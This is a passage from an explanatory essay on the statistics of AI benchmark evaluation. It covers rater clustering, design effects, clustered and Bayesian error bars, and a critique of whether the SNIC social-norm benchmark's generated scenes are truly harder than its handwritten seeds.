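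These calculations also treat each judgment as independent, although the same person usually judges many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real ratings to simulate how much this matters. In one dataset, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of judgments needed to distinguish two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A strict rater is strict about the whole batch, so 20 judgments from one person give the builder less information than 20 from different people.

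Their results also complicate the advice about accuracy. One rater per item worked best for the toxic comments at the smallest sufficient budget, but 40 worked best for chatbot safety. Neither number may suit questions about norms, so a builder would do better to run a pilot with about 20 raters per item and see how much they disagree.

EgoNormia allowed each annotator to judge up to 200 items, more than a tenth of the final set, although the average was 34. A lower cap would reduce the influence of any one person's habits at little extra cost.

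### Who the raters are

Adding raters doesn't help if they all share a view that others would reject. EgoNormia's annotators all lived in the United States, but its clips come from Ego4D, which was filmed around the world, so an American's idea of a polite distance may have become the keyed answer for a scene filmed in another country. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that norms differ between cultures and warn that their answer keys may reflect the annotators' backgrounds. Using experts doesn't remove the problem. MoReBench's experts were mostly from Western countries, and Handoko and colleagues leave comparisons between cultures to future work.

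None of these benchmarks measured how much its answer key would change with raters from other places. NormBank's disagreement over the Cambodian New Year shows that a rater's knowledge of a custom can change a label, but one case can't show how often this happens. The D3code dataset covers many more cases, with 4,309 people from 21 countries rating 4,554 items, but they judged whether texts were offensive, not what someone should do.

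Pooling raters from different countries can produce a misleading answer key. Suppose 80% of people in one country expect guests to take off their shoes at the door, compared with 20% in another. If 70% of the raters come from the first country and the rest from the second, an average of 62% of all raters will expect it. The norm will look contested, although most people within each country agree. If all the raters come from the first country, the norm will look settled everywhere. The builder can tell these cases apart only by recording where each rater lives and tallying each country's answers separately.

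Separate counts require many judgments. With ten raters from each of 21 countries, each item would need 210, so 1,000 judgments would cover fewer than five items. Fewer are needed if the item says where the scene takes place and the raters know that place. The question is then narrower, such as whether a dinner guest in Osaka should take off their shoes, and ten people from Osaka can answer it.

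## How precisely an expanded set measures

Even when every answer key is right, a benchmark score depends partly on which items the builder happened to include. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The accuracy is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically miss:

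SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of items. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If someone drew many new sets of *n* items and calculated the interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

Phi-3 3.8B answered 27 of SNIC's 51 seed scenes correctly, or 53%. The standard error is 7 points, so the interval extends about 14 points either way, from 39% to 67%. For a model that scores 44% on 9,000 items, the same formula gives about 1 point either way. But the formula assumes that the items are independent, meaning that once you know the model's overall accuracy, knowing whether it got one item right doesn't help you predict whether it will get another right.

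### 9,000 variants from 51 seeds

Variants of one seed aren't independent. A model that hasn't learned to deal with hazards first will probably overlook the broken plate in the kitchen, the restaurant and the banquet hall, so the second and third mistakes add little information to the first.

Survey statisticians have long had the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work in 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the observations were independent. For clusters of *m* items each, it is approximately 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, which gives

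effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The correlation *r* is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between clusters. At *r* = 0, scores on variants of one seed are no more alike than scores on variants of different seeds. At *r* = 1, a model gets all the variants of a seed right or all of them wrong.

SNIC has about 176 variants per seed. The table applies the formula to a model that scores 44%, first with the 51 seeds as clusters and then with nine clusters, one per category. Abrams and colleagues report no error bars, so the values of *r* are illustrative.

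| *r* | Effective size, 51 clusters | 95% interval | Effective size, 9 clusters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | ±1.0 points | 9,000 | ±1.0 points |
| 0.1 | 485 | ±4.4 | 89 | ±10.3 |
| 0.3 | 168 | ±7.5 | 30 | ±17.8 |
| 1 | 51 | ±13.6 | 9 | ±32.4 |

Nine may be the better number of clusters. Jordan's mug scene has the same norm, task and setting as the handwritten spatula scene, but nothing else ties it to that seed rather than to the other five cooking seeds. If the program uses one template for each norm, all 1,000 cooking scenes come from the same template, and the six cooking seeds no longer count as separate sources. The correlation would probably be lower within a norm than among variants of one seed, because the scenes differ more. The two halves of the table therefore shouldn't be compared at the same *r*.

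Even with 51 clusters, the table somewhat overstates precision because it assumes that the clusters are equally large. SNIC has 1,000 variants in every category, but 16 seeds for serving with clean items and only two for decorative objects. If the program used the seeds within a category equally, each decorative seed produced 500 variants and each serving seed about 63. The average seed has 176 variants, but the average *variant* belongs to a cluster of about 272, because most variants are in the large clusters. Using 272 instead of 176 in the formula reduces the effective size at *r* = 0.3 from 168 to about 110. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes the same imbalance in a set of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, with clusters of 8 to 135 rows and an estimated effective size of 812.

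Generating more variants of the same seeds would barely improve precision. The effective size can't exceed the number of clusters divided by *r*, which is 170 for 51 seeds at *r* = 0.3. Ten variants per seed, or 510 items, would already give an effective size of 138, and the other 8,490 items raise that by only 30. Doubling the number of seeds, with ten variants each, would double the effective size from 138 to 276.

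The sampling error depends on what the score is meant to describe. If it describes only these 9,000 scenes, there is none. If it describes further scenes from the same templates, the error is about one point either way. The wider intervals apply when someone uses the score to say how well a model handles everyday norms, including norms and situations that no template covers.

### How large the correlation is in practice

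Some published results allow a rough guess at *r*. MGSM has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and translation preserves the answer. Miller found that the standard error on MGSM was 1.62 points when he allowed for clustering and 0.86 when he didn't. That implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a much higher correlation, 0.74, on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Of these benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic is built most like SNIC, and at a correlation of 0.74, SNIC's 9,000 items would be equivalent to about 69 independent ones. But on a set of programming tasks grouped by software project, the median correlation was only 0.034, since two bugs in one project can have little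 in common. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models mention, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, which reduced the effective sample from 2,400 answers to 407.

None of these involved judgments about norms, and the correlation also depends on the model. On the programming tasks, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. On SNIC, a model that picks mugs at random would have a correlation near zero if its chance of being right were the same in every scene, while a model that follows fixed rules, some of them wrong, could have a correlation near one.

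Asking the same question repeatedly produces the strongest clustering. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) put each of 225 scenarios about cultural values to each of 20 models at least 30 times. The models ran at temperature 0, so their answers hardly varied, and the median correlation between runs was 0.985. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but the median effective sample size was 227. Even 227 may be too high, because the researchers counted every scenario as independent, although a language model wrote many of them using 91 others as seeds.

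Asking each question more than once does help when a model's answers vary. In Miller's example, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Averaging two answers per question removes a third of the variance, and averaging four removes half. Repetition can't remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which repetition can't reduce. SNIC's open models ran at temperature 0.

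### Standard errors for clustered items

Builders don't have to guess *r* if they know which cluster each item belongs to. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists already use. In its simplest form, it is

SE (clustered) = (1/*n*) √( Σ*c* [ Σ*i* (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*) ]² )

where *s*ᵢ꜀ is the score on item *i* of cluster *c*, and *s̄* is the average score. The calculation adds up how far a cluster's items are above or below average, squares that total, and then adds the squares for all clusters. If the deviations within a cluster mostly have the same sign, they build up before the squaring and the standard error is large. If they have different signs, they cancel.

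Suppose a model gets all five variants right for two seeds and all five wrong for two others. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 11 points for these 20 items, but the clustered formula gives 25 points, the same as the ordinary formula gives for four independent items.

The correction can be large with real data too. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller's clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

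### When there are few items or few clusters

Both formulas rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many benchmarks are too small for this. They simulated 80,000 sets of results for models whose true accuracy they knew, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per set, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with smaller sets.

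The failure is easiest to see near 0% and 100%. If a model gets all 51 seed scenes right, the ordinary standard error is zero, which implies that the model couldn't have missed any in another set of scenes. An older formula, the Wilson interval, gives 93% to 100%. But for the 27 correct answers out of 51, it gives 40% to 66%, almost the same as the ordinary interval. So the objection makes little practical difference for a set the size of SNIC's seed set, as long as the items are independent and the scores are in the middle of the range.

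It makes more difference with clusters. In simulations with clustered questions, neither the ordinary nor the clustered formula gave intervals that contained the truth as often as they should have. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of possible values and weights them by how well they fit the results:

1. Draw many possible values for the model's overall accuracy and for how much its accuracy varies between clusters.
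2. For each pair of values, calculate how probable the observed number of right answers in each cluster would be.
3. Redraw the pairs in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the redrawn accuracies.

Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tested, only this one had the right coverage at every size. The comparison somewhat favours it, because the simulated results came from the statistical model it assumes. When they changed the assumptions behind the simulated data, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the ordinary ones.

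Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem works for benchmarks with thousands of examples, so their disagreement with Miller is narrower than their title suggests. SNIC's expanded set has thousands of examples, but the reliability of the clustered formula depends on the number of clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from economics that the formula needs about 50. SNIC has barely enough if each of its 51 seeds is a cluster, but far too few if the clusters are nine templates.

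Qiu's experiment used real answers from a small mathematics model, which answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 of these problems, spread over many templates or concentrated in a few, and checked whether a 95% interval calculated from the 100 contained the model's score on the whole pool. The last column gives the results for a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole templates at random and recalculates the score each time.

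| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary interval contains the pool score | Cluster bootstrap contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

All four designs use 100 problems, but the score varies about three and a half times as much with ten templates as with 100 templates. With ten, the ordinary interval misses the true score about half the time. Redrawing templates helps a great deal, but ten templates are too few for it to work properly. If each norm has only one template, no analysis of the results could separate the norm's difficulty from the quirks of its template.

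Qiu estimates *r* from other data and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs. Abrams and colleagues could estimate *r* for each of their 12 models from the answers they already have, if their generator recorded which seed and template produced each scene. Writing more seeds is the more basic remedy, because no formula can recover information about situations missing from the set.

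### Comparing two models

A builder often cares less about a model's exact accuracy than about whether it beats another model. When both models answer the same items, comparing their separate intervals wastes information, because an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends taking the difference in score on each item and calculating the standard error of those differences.

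Suppose models A and B answer 51 independent items. Both get the same 22 right and the same 17 wrong. On the remaining 12, A alone is right on nine and B alone on three. A scores 61% and B 49%, a difference of 12 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different items gives an interval of 19 points either way for the difference, while the paired calculation gives 13. Pairing narrows the interval substantially, but it still includes zero.

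McNemar's test, one of the methods in the software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), uses only the 12 items on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time.

To compare two models on an expanded set, the builder should average the differences between their scores within each seed, then measure how much those averages vary between seeds. When the models saw only the scene descriptions, GPT-4.1 scored 57.0% on SNIC's 9,000 items and Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.1%. If the items were independent, this 2.9-point gap would be well beyond chance. But if GPT-4.1's lead varied across the 51 seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for its average lead would extend 5.5 points either way (1.96 × 20/√51), and the ranking would be uncertain.

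*Who Gets Named* seems to give the opposite advice. Because every model answered the same prompts, its analysis shuffled answers among the models within each prompt instead of widening the uncertainty in model comparisons to account for clustering. This is a sound way to test whether the models differ at all on those prompts, but it doesn't establish that the same model would lead on new prompts, which is what people usually want to know from a ranking. Establishing that requires including the variation between seeds.

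Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 1,000 independent questions, with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% rate of false alarms. His example uses each model's probability of giving the right answer. If answers are scored simply as right or wrong, and the two models' scores differ on 30% of items, about 2,600 questions would be needed. An effective size of 168 would be enough to detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

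Comparing many models adds another source of error, because some gaps will look significant by luck. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of the knowledge test MMLU and corrected for all 36 comparisons between them. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. Chandrahas had only total scores and so couldn't compare the models question by question, which might have confirmed some of those gaps. SNIC's 12 models allow 66 comparisons.

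### What many variants are good for

Extra variants add little precision to an overall score, but they show things that one item per seed can't, most usefully how consistent a model is within a seed. Suppose two models each answer ten variants of each of ten seeds, and both score 60%. Model A gets every variant right for six seeds and every variant wrong for the other four, while Model B gets six of the ten variants right for every seed.

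| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Seeds with all ten variants right | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chance that two variants of a seed are both right or both wrong | 100% | 47% |
| Ordinary standard error | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Clustered standard error | 15.5 points | 0 points |

With one item per seed, both models would be expected to get six out of ten, so the builder couldn't tell them apart. With ten items per seed, the builder can see that A probably lacks or misapplies four of the norms, and that changes to the objects or settings don't affect it. B is either affected by those changes or guessing in scenes where a guess is right 60% of the time. If a robot needs to know which mug to hand over, A's failures are much easier to find and fix.

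The last row of the table seems backwards, since the less consistent model has the smaller clustered standard error. B does equally well on every seed, so choosing other seeds would apparently make no difference to its score. A's score depends heavily on which seeds the builder chose. (A standard error of exactly zero is another case of the collapse that Bowyer and colleagues describe, and ten seeds are too few to take it literally.)

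Abrams and colleagues say that models were inconsistent even across nearly identical scenes. Their accuracy figures can't show this, because models A and B would have the same accuracy. The share of seeds or templates for which a model gives the norm-guided answer in every scene would be better evidence. A wrong answer key can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. If the cleaning template mislabels the towel scenes, a model that handles every scene sensibly will seem to fail on towels.

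Having many variants also lets a builder look for a model's worst case, which matters when even one bad answer would be harmful. Worst-case scores are comparable only between sets with the same number of variants per seed. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each variant right, independently, it will get ten out of ten for about 90% of seeds, but 176 out of 176 for only 17%. One wrong answer key among the 176 also makes a perfect model fail that seed.

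Finally, variants can measure the effect of changing one factor. Abrams and colleagues gave models the same 9,000 scenes with and without the Prolog description. Adding the description lowered Llama-3 3B's accuracy from 33.7% to 12.0% and raised Granite-3 2B's from 27.5% to 46.7%, while average accuracy across all the models hardly changed. Because the scenes were the same, differences in their difficulty can't explain these changes.

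A builder could study settings in the same way by placing every seed in both a kitchen and a garden. If the effect of moving from kitchen to garden varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, 51 seeds would be enough to estimate the average effect to within about 2 points. The accuracy itself might still be uncertain by 7.5 points, because seeds that are hard in both settings affect the accuracy but cancel out of the comparison.

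GYROval shows why both sides of a comparison should use the same seeds. It combines seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of values, with one scenario for each of the 224 combinations. The score is how often a model chooses the more secular or more emancipative of two options, neither of which is correct. Models chose that option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour but only 57% when acting for a user. Every theme and value appears equally often with each role, so an uneven mix of topics can't explain the gap. But each role has its own 56 stories, and some of the gap may come from differences between them. Rewriting each story for all four roles would remove those differences.

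## Whether the larger set is harder

Abrams and colleagues tested eleven of their twelve models on both the 51 handwritten scenes and the 9,000 generated ones. On average, the models did better on the handwritten scenes. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the larger set is harder because it has more variety and "challenging distractors", and that scaling up was therefore "not only useful, but necessary".

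### Two sets of scores

The table gives accuracy on both sets when the models saw only the description of the scene.

| Model | 51 seed scenes | 9,000 generated scenes | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 66.7% | 33.7% | −33.0 |
| Granite-3 2B | 52.5% | 27.5% | −25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.7% | 54.1% | −14.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 54.9% | 41.5% | −13.4 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 52.9% | 40.6% | −12.3 |
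| Phi-3 14B | 58.8% | 53.6% | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.1% | 43.4% | −3.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 42.6% | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.1% | 44.8% | −0.3 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 52.9% | 54.0% | +1.0 |
| Granite-3 8B | 39.2% | 47.8% | +8.6 |
| Average | 53.1% | 44.0% | −9.1 |

(Granite-3 2B's published score of 52.49% isn't possible with 51 scenes. It is probably a misprint for 52.94%, which is 27 right.)

The average score was 9.1 points lower on the larger set than on the seeds, but Granite-3 2B and Llama-3 3B account for much of that drop. Without them, the average falls from 51.6% to 46.9%, a drop of 4.7 points. Two models scored higher on the larger set. GPT-4.1, which had the highest score on the larger set, has no published score on the seeds.

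The correlation between models' scores on the seeds and on the larger set is only 0.04. Llama-3 3B, for example, came second on the seeds and second to last on the larger set. If the larger set were a harder version of the same test, most models would score lower on it, but the better models would still tend to rank higher. With eleven models and so few seed scenes, the true correlation could be much higher, but these results provide no evidence that the two sets measure the same ability.

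### More items don't lower the average

Adding items of the same kind makes a score more precise without changing its expected value. If a model would get 53% of all scenes like the seeds right, its expected score is 53% whether it is tested on 51 of those scenes or 9,000.

Variety doesn't lower a score by itself either. Moving scenes from kitchens to gardens lowers the score only if garden scenes are harder, and they could just as well be easier. Abrams and colleagues could check by comparing scores across settings within the 9,000 scenes.

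The SNIC paper says the variation makes it harder for models to identify the right norm *consistently*. Getting every scene right is harder with more scenes, but SNIC's scores are averages, which don't fall just because there are more scenes.

Even if the larger set were harder, that wouldn't show that expansion was necessary. Builders need harder items when models get nearly everything right, and these models got about half of the seeds wrong. There are still good reasons to expand a set of 51 scenes, such as testing one change at a time.

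So if the models really did worse on the larger set, something other than its size must have changed.

### Chance

Each seed score has a margin of error of about 14 points, because it comes from only 51 scenes. Only Llama-3 3B, Granite-3 2B and Qwen2.5 7B fell by more than their margins, even if we treat their scores on the larger set as exact. After correction for eleven comparisons, only the falls for Llama-3 3B and Granite-3 2B are still significant. For the other nine models, the change could be due to chance in which scenes Abrams and colleagues wrote and kept.

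The average is more reliable than a single model's score, but the improvement is limited because all eleven models answered the same 51 scenes. If those scenes were unusually easy, every model's score would have been higher. If the correlation between any two models' results across scenes were 0.3, the average would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The 9.1-point gap would be just outside that margin, while the 4.7-point gap without Granite-3 2B and Llama-3 3B would be well inside it.

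The number of models whose scores fell is weak evidence that the larger set is harder. Nine fell and two rose, and a split at least that uneven would happen 6.5% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely and the models were independent. But ten of the eleven models come from four families, so their results are probably not independent.

### A different mix of norms

The two sets contain the nine categories in different proportions. Norms 1 to 3, which are about serving with clean things, cleaning dirty ones and cooking with clean tools, account for 32 of the 51 seeds but only 3,000 of the 9,000 generated scenes.

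Suppose a model gets 60% of scenes right for Norms 1 to 3 and 40% for everything else, in both sets. Its scores are:

seed mix: (32 × 60% + 19 × 40%) / 51 = 52.5%

even mix: (3 × 60% + 6 × 40%) / 9 = 46.7%

The score falls by almost 6 points even though no scene is harder than before. In general, the fall is 0.29 times the gap between the models' scores on the two groups of norms. The models would have to score about 31 points higher on Norms 1 to 3 than on the rest to explain the whole 9.1 points, and about 16 points higher to explain the 4.7 points.

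A model's score could drop much more if it followed a simple rule. For example, a model that always hands over something clean, gets every serving and cooking scene under Norms 1 and 3 right, and gets everything else wrong would score 43% on the seeds (22 of 51) and 22% on the larger set (2,000 of 9,000).

Some evidence suggests that changing the mix of categories affects scores. Half of the human responses to the seeds chose only the expected object. If every category counts equally, as in the larger set, that figure drops to 48%. The drop for people is small because they did well on Norms 4 and 5, which the seed set hardly covers.

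The effect may also differ in direction between models. Abrams and colleagues found strong negative correlations between some categories. For example, models that did better on cooking with clean tools tended to do worse when hazards conflicted with dirty items. The researchers suggest that models prioritize certain tasks even when safety should come first. Whatever the cause, giving the conflicts more weight would lower some models' scores and raise others', which could help explain why Granite-3 8B improved.

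Abrams and colleagues could remove this difference by scoring each category separately on the seeds and averaging the nine scores. The result would be imprecise, because two of the categories have only two seeds each, and each of those four seeds would count for an eighteenth of the total. The margin of error for a single model would grow from about 14 points to 17.

### A different kind of scene

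The generated scenes and requests also differ in form from the handwritten ones. The handwritten spatula scene has a numbered list of objects, while the generated mug scene names its objects in a single sentence and leaves out where they are and who owns them. The handwritten requests shown in the paper all name a kind of object ("hand me the spatula"), whereas 4,000 of the generated requests are "pick it up".

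Format alone can change these models' scores by as much as the gap in question. When Abrams and colleagues added the Prolog description to the same 9,000 scenes, the eleven models' scores rose or fell by an average of 8 points.

The two models with the largest falls were also the two that Abrams and colleagues single out as unusually sensitive to this change. Granite-3 2B scored 52.5% on the seeds and 27.5% on the larger set, but 46.7% on the larger set with the Prolog added. The scenes, norms and wrong objects were the same in both runs, so most of the larger set's apparent difficulty for this model came from how the scenes were presented. Adding the Prolog had the opposite effect on Llama-3 3B, whose score fell from 33.7% to 12.0%, below the roughly 16% expected from picking an object at random. A model that scores worse than random guessing is probably having more trouble with the input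 or the required form of answer than with subtle distractors.

The change of format might also have made the scenes harder in a useful way. In the spatula scene, someone could choose the right answer without thinking about cleanliness, because only one spatula both belonged to the speaker and lay on the counter. The mug scene removes that shortcut. If many seeds had similar shortcuts, then part of the 53.1% came from them and the lower score is the better measure. That would be a good argument for how the generated scenes are written, but not for having more of them, because 51 scenes in the new format would have shown the same thing.

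### Harder distractors or worse keys

The distractors may be harder, which is the explanation Abrams and colleagues prefer. About 15% of the generated scenes have eight objects, while the handwritten ones have five to seven. But an extra object doesn't make a scene harder if it isn't a plausible answer, such as a stapler when the request is for a mug, and the two scenes in the paper have the same number of competing objects.

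If competing objects make the scenes hard, the existing results should show lower accuracy in scenes with three mugs than in scenes with two, for the same norm and the same form of request. Guessing alone would cause some drop, since a model that picks a mug at random would be right a third of the time instead of half. A larger drop would suggest that the wrong mugs also mislead models that aren't just guessing.

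Wrong answer keys would lower scores too. If a model gets 53.1% of correctly keyed scenes right and never matches a wrong key, about 17% of the larger set, or 1,540 scenes, would have to be wrongly keyed for its score to fall by 9.1 points. That share would be higher if the model sometimes matched a wrong key. This is a lot of errors, so wrong keys probably don't explain the whole gap, but a single bad rule could affect up to 1,000 scenes.

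Participants' votes filtered the handwritten scenes, but nobody voted on the variants. Some variants have probably lost whatever made their seed clear, and models would do worse on those for the same reason people would. Comparing the models' scores on all 120 handwritten scenes with their scores on the 51 that passed would give an idea of how much the filter matters.

### Where the difficulty lies

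The runs with a list of norms help narrow down the possibilities. When the prompt included the scene, its Prolog description and the list, the twelve models averaged 70.5%, compared with 43.6% for the same input without the list. GPT-4.1 reached 99.6% with the list, missing about 36 of 9,000 scenes. GPT-4o mini rose from 51.4% without the list to 93.6% with it.

The variety of settings and the extra objects were therefore hardly an obstacle for these two models. Once they knew which rule the builders had in mind, they could find the right mug among six objects in a banquet hall. They had lacked either the rule or the knowledge that it was the one to use. The same gap would presumably appear on the 51 seeds, so a large collection of scenes isn't needed to reveal it. Abrams and colleagues ran the seeds only without the list, so their results can't confirm this.

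By contrast, the smaller models made many errors even when given the norms. Llama-3 3B scored only 26.6%, and Granite-3 2B scored 60.7%. They may well struggle with long lists of objects or with applying a stated rule, so the larger set could be harder for them in roughly the way Abrams and colleagues suggest.

GPT-4.1's near-perfect score also suggests that the answer keys almost always follow from the listed norms, so the generator probably has few programming errors. But people could still disagree with the keys. Suppose someone who is cleaning asks for the towel, and there is a clean one and a dirty one. A model that had read "clean items that are dirty" would pick the dirty towel and be marked right. Without the list, it might sensibly pick the clean one for wiping and be marked wrong. Scenes like this would make the larger set look hard without the norms and easy with them, which is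 the pattern in SNIC's results.

### What people would score

The models' average of 53.1% on the seeds doesn't show that they are as good as people, even though only 50% of human responses chose the expected object alone. Participants could tick several objects, and another 34% of responses included the expected object along with others. If those participants had been made to pick one object and had chosen at random between two they had ticked, the human score would have been about 67%. If they had all chosen the expected object, it would have been 84%.

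The models' 53.1% could therefore be slightly above the human score or about 30 points below it. There is no human range to compare with on the larger set. If people also scored 9 points lower on the generated scenes than on the seeds, the drop would reflect something about the scenes that affects everyone, such as unclear requests. If people's scores stayed the same, the larger set would be harder for models in particular.

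The models in the comparison are also old, dating from 2024 and 2025. All except the two GPT models have at most 14 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form. Difficulty depends on the model being tested, so even a well-established gap for these models would be weak evidence about current ones.

### The same dispute in arithmetic

A dispute over templates has gone much further in school arithmetic, where norms and votes don't complicate the results. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school mathematics, into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them. Most models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the originals had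 leaked into the models' training data, and hypothesised that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

Their statistical test treated each model's score on the 100 originals as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) treated it as an estimate with its own error. With that error included, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

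Two of those four significant results may come from copying errors in the original table. They are the results for Gemma-7b, one of the three models that did worse, and Llama3-8b, the one that did better. The table gives the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b the same score on the new problems, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original problems. It also gives both versions of Llama3-8b the same score on the new problems, 74.6%.

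Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided the problem by rerunning 20 of the models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so it compares each problem with its own variants. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants, before correction for multiple tests. The basic Gemma-7b was no longer among them. So some models did decline, but the decline was much less general than the original paper implied.

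The new problems may be harder than the originals because they use larger numbers. In one template, a child has several sorts of toy. The original problem has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make mistakes in addition and used this to estimate the effect of the larger numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, the larger numbers would lower the chance of getting all the arithmetic in this problem right by 4.5 points, compared with the model's overall fall of 5.9 points on the benchmark. For Llama3-8b, the effect was less than one point. These estimates cover only one template, but Długosz and colleagues found that numbers were larger across the whole set. When they accounted for this, the decline was no longer significant for four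 of the eight models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the numbers stayed within a range where models calculate almost perfectly. They found that 98.9% of Gemma2-9B's calculations on GSM8K were correct, and 98.3% on the new versions. If each problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the share of problems without an arithmetic error by about 2 points. Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell by almost 8 points, so arithmetic seems to explain only part of its decline. Długosz and colleagues also could explain that model's results only by patterns it had learned in training, so the original explanation holds up fairly well for Gemma2-9B.

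In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, so any variation in results between versions is a sign that understanding is missing. This is a reasonable test of consistency, but it doesn't support the separate claim that the new versions are harder, because a model can be inconsistent and have the same average score on both sets.

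Mirzadeh and colleagues also deliberately made problems harder, and the result is much clearer. In one problem, the solver must find the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The researchers made an easier version without the price change and two harder versions, one with a second price change and one with a second price change and a discount. The table gives accuracy at each level of difficulty for the full set of templates.

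| Model | One clause removed | Standard version | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

Phi-3.5-mini's score falls at every step, so longer problems are almost certainly harder for it. They also need more arithmetic, so the drop doesn't prove that its reasoning fails. The same changes made no clear difference for o1-preview. If distractors had made SNIC's scenes harder, a similar series with one, two and three competing mugs could have shown it.

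The arithmetic dispute also suggests that wrong answer keys can make a new set look harder than it is. Mirzadeh and colleagues added remarks that were meant to be irrelevant, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original remarks weren't public, so a language model wrote 945 new ones. With all of them included, scores fell about as much as in the original paper. Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked whether each remark was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected remark was that three of a basketball player's baskets were later ruled to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 that passed, the models lost at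 most 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that much of the difficulty came from faulty items, with two reservations. A set of 117 problems is too small to rule out a fall of a few points. A language model used as a filter may also remove the remarks that confuse language models, whether or not they would confuse a person. Claude Opus kept 36% of the remarks and the other checker kept 12%, so the two often disagreed, but the falls were close to zero with either one.

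### From four options to ten

To make the options harder, *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write six more wrong answers for most questions, raising the number of options from four to ten. Models scored 16% to 33% lower than on the original MMLU. GPT-4o fell from 87.4% to 72.6%, but its lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from about 1 point to 9, so the new test also separated strong models better.

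Some of the 14.8-point fall comes from guessing. If GPT-4o answered 83% of the original questions correctly without guessing and chose at random on the rest, it would score 87.4% with four options and about 85% with ten, a drop of 2.5 points.

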